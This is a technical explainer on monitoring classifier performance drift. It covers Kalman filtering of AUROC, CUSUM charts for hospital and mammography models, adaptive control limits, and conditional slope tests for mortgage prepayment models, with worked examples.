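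### Two ways to raise an alert

The hospital can test the standardised surprise, the gap between the reading and the old estimate divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{old estimate}}{\sqrt{P^- + R}}$$

For the reading of 0.75, z is −1.69 in the large window and −0.57 in the small one. With a limit of −1.645, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in each window, only the large window raises an alert.

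This test detects sudden falls better than slow ones. In a slow decline, the estimate follows the readings down, so each new reading is only slightly below its predicted value. If the AUROC falls by 0.005 a month (0.06 a year) in large windows, the estimate lags about 0.012 behind, which is half a standard error of the difference between a reading and its prediction. The test then raises an alert in about one month in eight, compared with one in twenty for an unchanged classifier.

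Averaging surprises over several months helps detect a real fall. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026), which concerns AI agents, averages the squared surprise over the last three steps. For AUROC, the hospital should average the surprises without squaring them, because squaring would make a rise count as much as a fall.

The other way is to use the filtered estimate and its variance. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, defines a region of acceptable values and raises an alert when the probability that the current value lies inside it drops below a threshold. If the hospital accepts any true AUROC of at least 0.75, the probability that the value is unacceptable is

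$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.75 - \text{estimate}}{\sqrt{P}}\right)$$

The reading of 0.75 raises this probability from 1.3% to 7% in the large window and to 1.5% in the small one. A second reading of 0.75 from a large window raises it to 19%. Unlike the surprise, this probability keeps growing during a slow decline, and it falls if the classifier recovers. That matters in a hospital, which usually keeps operating while it investigates.

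The region must stay fixed, because if the hospital compared each estimate with the previous one, a classifier whose AUROC fell a little every month would always look acceptable.

The threshold on the probability of an unacceptable value needs its own calibration, because that probability is not a false-alarm rate. Ross simulated inspecting 500 items at each step while the defect rate rose gradually from 1% to 4%. Any rate above 2% was unacceptable. The table shows the effect of the threshold.

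| Alert when the probability of an acceptable rate is below | Average delay after crossing 2% (steps) | Average alerts before crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 0.258 |
| 0.1 | 8.97 | 0.006 |

Ross chose 0.985 to give about one false alarm per 200 steps when nothing changes. Some of the early alerts in the table are useful warnings because the rate was already rising.

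### What Q costs

Q determines how quickly the filter discounts older data. The next table is based on a long run of equal windows, a true AUROC that starts at 0.80, and a rule that raises an alert when the filtered estimate is below 0.775. A false alarm is a month in which the rule raises an alert while the true AUROC is still 0.80. The delay is the number of months from a sudden fall in the true AUROC to 0.75 until the average filtered estimate drops below 0.775.

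| Assumed monthly step (√Q) | Gain, large | False alarms, large | Delay, large | Gain, small | False alarms, small | Delay, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.10 | under 0.1% | 7 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0.005 | 0.23 | under 0.1% | 3 | 0.06 | 4% | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.11 | 11% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 3% | 1 | 0.21 | 19% | 3 |

A step of 0.01 works well for large windows. No step works well for small windows, because the hospital either waits more than two years for an alert or has frequent false alarms. Smoothing can only pool positives from different months, which delays the alert. The rule in the table also uses a fixed floor of 0.775, which is too strict for small windows. A limit based on P would give small windows fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

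The false alarms also come in runs. Consecutive estimates use mostly the same readings, so one bad month can keep the estimate below the limit for several months. Investigators should count such a run as one alert.

Lee and colleagues choose the Q that makes the surprises so far most likely, given the standard errors that the filter predicts for them. Their filter also tracks the current slope, so it can follow a steady rise or fall, as a trend line does in retrospect. In 100 simulated epidemics for each of four testing schemes, the filter was much more accurate than the raw daily estimates. But the chosen Q varied widely between simulations and was sometimes practically zero, and they advise treating it as a tuning parameter.

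A hospital with 12 monthly readings can learn even less about Q. It can instead choose a starting value by judging how much the AUROC is likely to drift. For example, a typical step of 0.01 a month amounts to a typical change of about 0.035 a year. It can then simulate a classifier with a constant AUROC at its past window sizes, as in the simulation section, and adjust Q and the limit until the number of false alarms is tolerable.

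### A filter for a COVID-19 mortality model

Liu, Kirkland and Srivastava (2024) applied a Kalman filter to AUROC in *A Kalman Filter Based Framework for Monitoring the Performance of In-Hospital Mortality*. Their model predicts each day whether a COVID-19 patient will die within two days. They trained it on 2020 data from a hospital in Minneapolis and tested it on data from the next two years. The monthly AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 and varied most when the hospital had few patients. The filtered AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.95, and they concluded that the model was stable.

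The paper estimates R, the filter's measurement-noise variance, with DeLong's method, but when positives are few it uses an upper bound, 1/p + 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives. Its example of a case that needs the bound has 10 positives and 490 negatives, the same as the small window. The bound gives a standard error of 0.32, almost four times the Hanley–McNeil value, so the window would barely change the filter's estimate. Multiplying the bound by A(1 − A), where A is the AUROC, makes it tighter, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean A has a variance of at most A(1 − A). For an AUROC of 0.80, this gives a standard error of 0.13.

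The prediction step also differs from P + Q because it rescales the previous variance to the number of positives and negatives in the current window. If the spread of the scores has not changed, a smaller window increases P⁻ and R by the same factor, so K stays the same. Without the switch to the upper bound, the filter would have the same flaw as the EWMA, giving a month with 10 positives as much weight as one with 200.

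The published intervals are far too narrow. The hospital had 88 deaths in its 2022 data, about 7 a month. Even if each death supplied two independent positives, or about 14 a month, a monthly AUROC of 0.83 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.13, but the interval for September 2022 is ±0.004. The filtered AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.881 that month, which corresponds to a Kalman gain of 0.43. With a predicted variance P⁻ of 0.0005 and 14 positives, the standard formula would give a gain of about 0.1.

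Taken literally, the intervals contradict the conclusion, because they show a clear fall in the filtered AUROC, from between 0.929 and 0.931 in January 2021 to between 0.875 and 0.881 in October 2022. With realistic intervals, the data are compatible with either a stable model or a real fall of several hundredths. Contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest, the filter does not solve the problem of repeated checks by shrinking the variance, because each month's interval still has its own chance of a false alarm.

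The filter was tested on one artificial series of 60 steps. The number of cases first shrank from 5,000 to 50 at a constant AUROC, then the positive rate fell to 2%, and finally the AUROC fell while the number of cases grew again. The result was judged from a plot, and no false-alarm rate or detection delay was reported. There appear to be no applications of the Kalman filter to AUROC from 2025 or 2026. The recent studies by Lee's team and by Ross track infection and defect rates instead.

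### Where the filter fails

Suppose the AUROC suddenly drops from 0.80 to 0.70 when the windows are small and the Kalman gain is 0.11. Three months later, the filtered estimate averages 0.77. Pooling the same three months without a filter would give 0.70 on average, with a standard error of 0.05.

Liu (2026) reports a similar problem in *ADE-PRF*, a software company's study of AI agents. The Kalman filter forecast a health score eight hours ahead and was too optimistic when an event caused the score to fall. A simple exponential forecast was more accurate. The evidence is weak because the study covers only 15 days and uses the company's own composite score.

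If the hospital knows about an event, such as a new laboratory machine, it can raise Q for that month only. Allowing for a step of 0.05 would raise the gain in a small window from 0.11 to 0.31. For unexpected events, Ross describes a model in which the true value usually drifts but occasionally jumps.

When AUROC is near 1, the usual 95% interval can extend above 1, which is impossible for an AUROC. In a small window with an AUROC of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.038, it extends to 1.04. The hospital can instead filter the logit of AUROC, ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit. The standard error on that scale is the ordinary one divided by A(1 − A). Converted back to AUROC, the interval is 0.72 to 0.998, with most of its width below the estimate.

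A window with an AUROC of 1 has an infinite logit, and such windows are common when positives are few. The hospital can avoid the problem by subtracting the old estimate from the new reading on the ordinary AUROC scale and dividing the difference by A(1 − A), where A is the old estimate. A reading of 1 after an estimate of 0.97 then counts as a rise of about 1.03 on the logit scale.

The Kalman filter assumes that each reading comes from new data, so overlapping windows can make its standard error too small. If the hospital updates a three-month window every month, each patient is counted in three readings, and the standard error can be too small by a factor of up to about 1.7 (the square root of 3). Separate monthly windows avoid this, and the filter pools the data across months.

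Correlated cases cause the same problem even without overlap. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the effective sample size of an exponentially weighted average as (1 + α)/(1 − α), where α is the weight kept on the past, so α = 0.98 gives 99 independent cases. On a stream of electricity prices, a fixed classifier's results were so correlated over time that the effective sample size for recall was about 21 times smaller, or roughly 5 cases. On a stream of flight delays, it was only 2.4 times smaller. The daily predictions for the COVID-19 patients are also correlated, because the same patient appears on several days.

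As with control limits, the hospital should not compute R by putting a window's own reading into the Hanley–McNeil formula, because the filter would then give more weight to readings that are high by chance than to those that are low by chance. Suppose the estimate is 0.80, P⁻ is 0.0005, and two small windows give readings of 0.65 and 0.95. The low reading has a gain of 0.05 and would lower the estimate by 0.008, while the high one has a gain of 0.18 and would raise it by 0.027. Over many months, this bias can hide a real fall in AUROC.

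DeLong's method has a worse version of this problem. If every positive in a window outranks every negative, all the shares equal 1 and the estimated standard error is zero. The gain is then 1, so a single lucky window with 10 positives would replace the filter's history with an AUROC of 1. The upper bound used by Liu and colleagues prevents this. So does computing R from the old estimate, which also removes the bias towards high readings.

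## Medical imaging models monitored with cumulative sums

A mammography model can score hundreds of images a day, so a clinic can measure its performance daily instead of monthly. One day's figure is noisy, but a small fall that lasts pushes most days below the baseline. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial process control, adds up these shortfalls until the total is too large to be noise. (The Page-Hinkley test for data streams is the same chart with a running average in place of the fixed baseline.)

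### Adding up shortfalls

For each window, the chart divides the shortfall by the standard error and subtracts an allowance k. It adds the result to the previous sum, but never lets the sum drop below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{reading}_t}{SE} - k\right)$$

The chart raises an alert when the sum exceeds a control limit h. The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up in the sum. The floor at zero stops a run of good months from offsetting a later fall and hiding it.

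The table follows the hospital's classifier through six large windows, with a baseline AUROC of 0.80, k = 0.25 and h = 4.

| Month | AUROC | Shortfall in standard errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 5.23 |

The alert comes in month 6, although no single reading was below the standard-error limit of 0.768.

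The average run length is the average number of windows until the first alert. It should be long when AUROC has not fallen, because the alert is then a false alarm, and short after a real fall, because it is then the detection delay. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical results, describes the same trade-off for charts that track individual surgeons.

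The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. If an unchanged classifier has a 0.5% chance of an alert in every window, the average run length is 200 windows, but half of such charts give a false alarm within 138 windows and one in ten within 21.

### Denoised mammograms

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) tested the chart in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They first simulated a metric that dropped suddenly from 0.86 to 0.83 and had a daily standard deviation of 0.05. In one version, they drew the daily values from a normal distribution. In the other, they computed the daily AUROC of a small neural network trained on two artificial classes. The charts also had a second sum for rises. Each row of the table averages 1,000 runs.

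| k | h | Delay, normal values (days) | Days between false alarms | Delay, AUROC (days) | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 27 | 404 | 26 | 468 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 | 1,251 | 39 | 474 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 | 160 | 1,038 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 62,519 | 387 | 9,935 |

AUROC has delays close to those for normal values, but its false alarms are 2.6 to 8 times as frequent in three of the four rows. Skew is a likely reason, because a standard deviation of 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.86 corresponds to about 22 positives a day, few enough for low estimates to be more extreme than a normal distribution predicts. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) warns that limits derived for normal data can give a quite different run length when the data are not normal, and estimates the limits by bootstrap.

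Raising h from 4 to 5 at k = 0.6 left the interval between AUROC false alarms almost unchanged, when it should have roughly tripled. An error in the assumed baseline could explain this, but skew does not. A CUSUM chart adds the same baseline error to the sum in every window, so a higher limit only postpones the alert.

The allowances in this simulation are also too large. The usual allowance, k, is half the smallest shift worth detecting. The simulated fall is 0.6 standard deviations, so k should be 0.3. With k = 0.6, the allowance cancels the fall, and the sum reaches the limit only by chance. With k = 1, the sum tends to shrink even after the fall. By a standard approximation for normal data, a chart with k = 0.3 and h = 12 would have about the same false-alarm interval as a chart with k = 1 and h = 4, but would detect the fall in about 39 days instead of 184.

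For the test on real images, Prathapan's team used the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) and the model that won a 2022 mammography challenge. EMBED's screening exams include few cancers, so the team monitored specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that the model calls negative. In each run, the model scored 100 exams a day for 60 days, then exams denoised with a median filter for 60 more days. The filter raised the average specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, an increase of about 1.6 times the daily standard deviation of 0.025.

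| k | h | Average delay (days) | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | no false alarms |

The delays are short because the shift is large compared with the noise. The false-alarm intervals are less certain, because 1,000 runs of 60 days before the change give only 60,000 days, so the 14,979-day interval is based on about four false alarms. The 285-day interval may also be too long, because each run started with both sums at zero and had little time to accumulate noise. For independent normal readings, theory gives 168 days at those settings.

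Specificity can rise without the model improving. If the filter lowered every score, including those of cancers, the model would raise fewer false alerts but miss more cancers, and its AUROC might not change. Specificity can be estimated precisely because it uses only negatives, which are plentiful, but it therefore can't show whether positives still rank above negatives. At a positive rate of 2%, 100 exams a day would include about two positives, far too few for a daily AUROC.

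The journal version, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), monitors the test negativity rate, the share of all exams that the model calls negative. The rate can be calculated without outcomes, so the clinic doesn't have to wait for biopsies. For a drift of 1.5 standard deviations, the chart raised an alert within 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 exams a day, the team expects almost no false alarms in 60 days. They also find that the chart works on non-normal data when tuned to small shifts, which is consistent with the first row of the AUROC simulation.

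A drift of 1.5 standard deviations is larger in percentage points when there are fewer exams. If 84% of exams test negative, the negativity rate over 40 exams has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the drift is about 9 points. With 400 exams, it would be under 3 points. The negativity rate also changes when cancers become more or less common, and it can stay level while the model's ranking of exams gets worse.

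### Alerts caused by a different mix of patients

In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) charted sensitivity, the share of positives that the model flags. They trained a model on EMBED and simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images, with roughly 34 positives per batch. After batch 100, they increased the share of images from women aged 80 or over, or from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, by 30 percentage points. With limits at four standard deviations, the chart detected the drop in sensitivity quickly and gave only a few false alarms.

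The model did not change in this experiment, so the alert reflects the case mix. Alerts also depend on the metric monitored. In EMBED, the model's sensitivity fell with age while its AUROC rose, so an influx of older women could trigger a sensitivity chart without triggering an AUROC chart.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of a monitoring service for imaging models, adjusts its chart for case mix. For each imaging finding, a regression on baseline cases predicts how likely the model is to report it, given facts such as the patient's age and sex. The chart then accumulates evidence that the odds of a report have doubled or halved relative to that prediction. If the population gets older, the expected rate changes along with the observed one. Like the negativity rate, though, the chart tracks only what the model reports and doesn't measure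 whether those reports are correct.

### Why a fixed limit fails when windows change size

Most of these charts assume that every window has the same standard error. If the hospital set up its chart for large windows and kept dividing by 0.019 after the windows shrank, a typical small-window error of 0.085 would count as 4.4 standard errors, which is above the limit of 4. The chart would give a false alarm every four or five months even if the classifier had not changed. A chart that kept dividing by 0.085 in large windows would need a year to detect a fall that it could detect in two months with the correct standard error.

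The simplest fix is to divide each shortfall by its own window's standard error, calculated from the baseline AUROC and that window's numbers of positives and negatives. Suppose AUROC drops by 0.05 and stays at the lower level, with no noise. If the monthly windows are large, the drop is 2.6 standard errors, so with k = 0.25 the sum grows by 2.35 a month and passes the alert threshold of 4 in the second month. If the windows are small, the drop is 0.59 standard errors, the sum grows by 0.34 a month, and the alert comes in about the twelfth month.

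The next table includes noise, using the same normal approximation as before. It counts only alerts for a fall.

| h | Months between false alarms | Delay, large windows (months) | Delay, small windows (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 142 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 251 | 3 | 17 |

The false-alarm column applies to both window sizes, because every standardised reading has a standard deviation of 1. The small windows lose speed instead.

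This repair depends on an accurate standard error, and a cumulative sum magnifies any error in it. If the scores are normally distributed, the small window's standard error is 0.069 rather than 0.085. A chart with h = 4 that divides by 0.085 would then give a false alarm about every 200 months instead of every 77. Skewed estimates have the opposite effect, making false alarms more frequent.

Dividing by the standard error also gives small windows more weight than they deserve. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, add up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the data fit a specified change than no change. For a fall of 0.05 in AUROC and roughly normal estimates, the monthly contribution would be

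$$W_t = \frac{0.05}{SE_t^2}\left(\text{baseline} - \text{reading}_t - 0.025\right)$$

After such a fall, a large window adds 3.4 to the cumulative sum on average and a small one adds 0.17, a ratio of about 19. Under the simpler rule, the ratio is 7. But the noise in these contributions varies with the window, so no single threshold h gives the same false-alarm rate in every month.

Shen, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Poisson Count Data with Probability Control Limits*, show that a fixed CUSUM limit can give more or fewer false alarms than intended when population size doesn't change as assumed. They simulated counts of events, such as cancer cases, in populations that grew, shrank, stayed constant or varied at random. They set each limit to give an average of 370 steps between false alarms under one assumed pattern. When the actual pattern was different, the average ranged from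 256 to 1,036 steps.

### Recomputing the limit every month

Shen's team proposed a limit that depends on the sample sizes seen so far. They tested it on an EWMA chart, and Huang, Shu and colleagues (2016), in *CUSUM procedures with probability control limits for monitoring processes*, extended the idea to CUSUM charts. For the hospital's AUROC, each month would go as follows:

1. Count the positives and negatives, then simulate 10,000 AUROC estimates from an unchanged classifier with exactly those numbers.
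2. Add each simulated estimate's contribution to a sum drawn at random from last month's simulated sums, leaving out those that raised an alert.
3. Set the limit at the 99th percentile of the new sums, and raise an alert if the real sum is above it.
4. Discard the simulated sums above the limit and keep the rest for next month.

The chance of a false alarm in any month, if there has been none before, is then 1% whatever the window sizes. Aytaçoğlu, Driscoll and Woodall (2023), in *Design of adaptive EWMA control charts using the conditional false alarm rate*, call this the conditional false alarm rate. The average run length is one divided by this rate, or 100 months. The total chance of a false alarm still grows over the years, whereas a sequential test keeps it below a fixed level. With the standardised sum and k = 0.25, the limit is about 2.1 in the first month, because noise has had no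 time to build up, and later rises to about 4.5.

The method does not need a forecast of future window sizes. In Shen's simulations, the average run length was between 369 and 372 under every population pattern, against a target of 370. Aytaçoğlu's team reduced the sample size from 8 to 5 after the 50th window and got average run lengths of 502 and 503, against a target of 500. Franck and colleagues aimed for 200 steps on their calibration chart and got between 205 and 234, whether each step had one case, three cases or a random number. They attribute the gap to yes-or-no outcomes being discrete. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, the chart took an average of 37 steps to raise an alert with one case per step and 20 steps with three.

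A changing case mix causes the same problem as a changing sample size. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015) finds that a fixed control limit for surgical outcomes gives very different run lengths for populations with different risks, and recomputes the limit for each patient. The hospital could similarly draw its simulated scores from validation patients reweighted to match the month's case mix.

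An error in the baseline can still cause false alerts after the limits are recomputed. Suppose the hospital measured its baseline on a validation set the size of a large window, and the result was one standard error too high. Each large window then adds 0.75 to the sum on average, so a chart with h = 4 raises an alert after about six months, although nothing has changed. One remedy is to give each simulated chart its own baseline, drawn from the range of values consistent with the validation data, which raises the limits. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, use a nested bootstrap for a related chart, with an outer loop for the uncertainty in the original data and an inner loop for the noise in future data.

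Teams using a CUSUM chart also have to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, used a CUSUM chart to track a gap in error rates between patient groups. With the limit set at six standard deviations, the chart detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after an average of 2.5 windows of 1,200 patients, but gave 27 false alarms. Some patient cohorts produced nearly all the misses and others nearly all the false alarms, so no single limit suited them all. The paper therefore recommends no default limit and advises teams to fix a target run length in advance, calibrate the limit on their own patients, and recalibrate when the population changes. In DIDSR's *AIM-CU*, a free tool from an FDA research division, the user likewise starts by entering an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool returns the chart's parameters and the expected delay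 in detecting a given drop.

### When doctors act on the predictions

A correct limit does not help if the outcomes have changed. Suppose the hospital's classifier predicts septic shock, and doctors start giving early antibiotics to patients with high scores. Some of these patients recover and are recorded as negatives, so their high scores look like the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose that, in the simulation with normal scores, doctors treat everyone who scores above 1.19, the median score of the positives, and the treatment prevents half of the events. In a large window, they treat about 310 patients. Without treatment, 100 of these would have been positive, but 50 of those 100 now become negatives. The recorded AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.73, and the chart would raise an alert in the second month, although the classifier is as good as before and the treatment works. Leaving out the treated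 patients doesn't help, because the AUROC among the rest is 0.72.

The chart can also miss a real fall. Suppose the hospital measured its baseline AUROC of 0.73 after the treatment began. The classifier then gets worse, and its AUROC without treatment falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If doctors notice and stop acting on its scores, the recorded AUROC rises to 0.75, which looks like an improvement.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, argue that charts of AUROC or error rates are biased in this setting. Correcting the bias by reweighting untreated patients requires their probability of going untreated, which is hard to estimate while doctors' trust in the model is changing. They propose monitoring how often the event occurs among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. Of those with a predicted risk of 30%, for instance,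 about 30% should still have the event. If treatment depends only on the prediction, the untreated patients at each risk level represent everyone at that level. The method also allows for other influences on treatment, as long as the bias they cause stays constant over time.

The CUSUM chart accumulates the gaps between outcomes and predicted risks. It sets its limits by simulating outcomes for the same untreated patients as if nothing had changed, so the limits adapt as doctors treat more or fewer high-risk patients. In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10% over the whole monitoring period, the actual rate exceeded 10% when the initial reference sample was small and approached 10% as the sample grew.

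Patients whom doctors almost always treat add little information to the chart. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change in risk was largest among high-risk patients, this over-trust made detection take much longer. In another simulation, doctors began to rely on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model got worse. This broke the assumption of constant bias, and the chance of detection fell by 30%. Where it is ethical, the hospital could withhold the predictions for a random share of patients, as in Corbin's blood-test study.

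Feng's team also applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alert for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated. Because the chart checks whether a given prediction still corresponds to the same risk, it would not raise an alert for a fall in AUROC caused only by patients becoming more alike.

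## Mortgage prepayment models: conditioning on the number of events

Homeowners in the United States can usually pay off a mortgage early, and when interest rates fall, many replace theirs with a cheaper loan. Prepayment ends the interest the loan's owner expected to earn, so lenders and investors use classifiers to predict which loans will be prepaid. The number of prepayments, which are the classifier's positives, changes sharply with interest rates. According to Liberty Street Economics' *The Great Pandemic Mortgage Refinance Boom* (2023), homeowners refinanced about 14 million mortgages between April 2020 and the end of 2021, as mortgage rates fell by nearly two percentage points. Rates then rose by about four points, and by early 2023 refinancing was close to a historic low.

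During a wave of prepayments, a monitoring team needs to know whether only the number of prepayments has changed or also which loans prepay. If only the number has changed, the team can adjust the overall level of the predictions, but if the pattern has changed, the model needs a review. Xu developed a method that takes the number out of the calculation and tests only the pattern.

### The loans and the models

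Freddie Mac buys mortgages from US lenders and publishes the loans' payment histories. Its *Single-Family Loan-Level Dataset General User Guide* (2026) describes a sample of 50,000 randomly chosen loans from each full year of origination. Xu used the 26 years from 1999 to 2024, which gives 1.3 million loans and 69.3 million loan-months (one loan in one month) through 2025. Up to 2015, borrowers prepaid in 1.5% of loan-months.

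Each monthly window, or "book", holds 20,000 loans, so an average month has about 300 positives. For a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error would be about 0.015, slightly smaller than in the hospital's large window.

Xu's main model uses boosted decision trees and was retrained every January on the previous ten years of data. The comparison models were versions frozen in 2003, 2006, 2009, 2012 and 2015, and a logistic regression with curved terms (splines). Xu took the reference values from 2001 to 2003, used 2004 to 2015 for development, and held out January 2016 to August 2025. Xu registered these periods, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading the loan records.

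### How the intercept cancels

Xu assumes that a loan's true log-odds of prepaying are α + βθ, where θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds for the model's predicted probability p. Changing the intercept α shifts every loan's true log-odds by the same amount. The slope β is the rise in the true log-odds when the predicted log-odds rise by 1. Perfect predictions have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A refinancing wave that triples every loan's odds adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the intercept and does not change the slope. If the gap in true log-odds between high-scoring and low-scoring loans narrows, the slope falls.

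The odds that loan i prepays are e^(α+βθᵢ). If the loans' outcomes are independent, the probability that exactly the loans in a set S prepay is

$$P(S) = \frac{\prod_{i \in S} e^{\alpha + \beta\theta_i}}{\prod_{\text{all } i} \left(1 + e^{\alpha + \beta\theta_i}\right)} = \frac{e^{\alpha m}\, e^{\beta T_S}}{D}$$

where m is the number of loans in S, T_S is the sum of their scores, and D is the denominator, which is the same for every set. Now suppose the team already knows that m loans prepaid. The probability that they were the loans in S is P(S) divided by the total probability of all sets of m loans. Every term in that total contains the same e^(αm) and the same D, so both cancel:

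$$P(S \mid m) = \frac{e^{\beta T_S}}{\sum_{|A| = m} e^{\beta T_A}}$$

The intercept is gone, and only the slope and the scores remain.

Suppose one of four loans prepays, and their scores are 0, −1, −2 and −3. At a slope of 1, their weights are e⁰, e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, or 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 1.553. The probability that the loan with a score of 0 is the one that prepaid is therefore 1/1.553, or 0.64.

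| Score of the loan that prepays | Probability at slope 1 | Probability at slope 0.5 | AUROC in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a slope of 1, the chance of exactly one prepayment is 48% at an intercept of 0 and 17% at an intercept of −2. If exactly one loan prepays, the probability that it is the top loan is 0.64 at both intercepts. The average AUROC is 0.83 at a slope of 1 and 0.69 at a slope of 0.5.

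In a month without prepayments, the only possible set of prepaid loans is the empty set, so its conditional probability is 1 at every slope. Such a month adds no evidence about the slope, whereas its AUROC would be undefined. Xu also ignores months with fewer than five prepayments.

A real loan book has too many possible sets of prepaying loans to list, but a computer can build up the sum in the denominator one loan at a time. The sum for m prepayments among the first k loans has two terms. The first covers the sets where loan k did not prepay, and equals the sum for m prepayments among the first k − 1 loans. The second covers the sets where it did, and equals e^(βθₖ) times the sum for m − 1 prepayments among the first k − 1 loans. For 300 prepayments among 20,000 loans, this takes about six million steps for each value of the slope.

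*E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families* (2023) explains that the statistician Abraham Wald conditioned on a total in 1947 to compare two proportions. His test takes one case from each group at a time and uses the probability of the two outcomes given their sum. Only pairs with exactly one event count, because pairs with no events or two events are uninformative.

### Why not just fit the intercept?

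A team could instead fit the intercept and slope together every month. On the two development series where Xu compared the methods, the slopes differed by at most 0.0014, so conditioning does not give a better monthly estimate when there are 300 positives. Its advantage is that the probability of each month's outcome no longer depends on the unknown intercept, which lets the team combine months in a test with an exact guarantee.

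Fixing the intercept at its original value when refitting the slope is a mistake. The median predicted log-odds were about −4.35, a monthly risk of 1.3%. If a wave adds 0.5 to every loan's log-odds, a fit with a fixed intercept can raise its predictions only by shrinking the slope. The slope falls by roughly 0.5/4.35 = 0.11, which is more than the 0.10 that Xu tolerates, even though the pattern of prepayments has not changed. In the mortgage data, the slope fitted this way had a −0.96 correlation with the intercept, so it mostly measured the number of prepayments.

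### Redrawing which loans prepay

The hospital could replay its past windows with a constant classifier and invented scores. Xu's resampling test is a more realistic replay, because it keeps each month's real loans, real scores and real number of prepayments:

1. Estimate the slope on the reference years. For the boosted trees, it was 0.759.
2. For each month, draw a new set of prepaying loans of the same size as the real one, using the conditional probabilities at that slope.
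3. Compute AUROC for the redrawn month, and repeat 64 times.
4. Compare the variance of the redrawn AUROCs across months with the variance of the real ones.

The table shows the share of the real variance that the redraws reproduce, with 95% intervals. It also covers the statistic that the ECB prescribes for credit models (the fall in AUROC divided by its standard error) and the slope fitted to each month. Shares are capped at 100%.

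| | Retrained, 2004–2015 | Frozen in 2003, 2004–2015 | Retrained, 2016–2025 | Frozen in 2015, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 78% (57–100) | 60% (43–100) | 70% (48–100) | 100% |
| ECB statistic | 87% (68–100) | 100% (82–100) | 100% (80–100) | 100% |
| Fitted slope | 38% (30–53) | 24% (19–34) | 47% (38–64) | 16% (14–31) |

For the retrained model, most of the movement in AUROC would have occurred even if the slope had never changed. Both of its intervals extend to 100%, so the AUROC series alone cannot rule out a constant slope. In the development years, the redraws reproduced all of the variance in the month-to-month changes. A committee that reacted to each monthly change in this model's AUROC would have been responding to something other than a change in the slope.

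The 78% includes more than sampling noise, because the redraws also reproduce the effects of changes in the loans. Xu repeated the test with larger books on 48 of the development months. The share of variance that the redraws did not reproduce was 20% with 20,000 loans, 15% with 60,000 and 29% with 120,000. If the reproduced 80% had been pure sampling noise, increasing the number of loans from 20,000 to 120,000 would have raised the unreproduced share from 20% to about 60%. So much of the reproduced variance probably came from changes in the mix of loans.

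The results also depend on the slope used in the redraws. For the retrained model, a slope of 1 raises the share from 78% to 90% in the development years and from 70% to 86% in the held-out years.

The slope changed over time, since a constant slope reproduces less than half of the variance of the monthly fits in every column. In the development years, the retrained model's slope had a correlation of −0.36 with the previous month's mortgage rate, compared with 0.02 in redraws with a constant slope. The scores separated prepaying loans from the others somewhat better when rates were low. This change is hardly visible in AUROC because other sources of variation are much larger.

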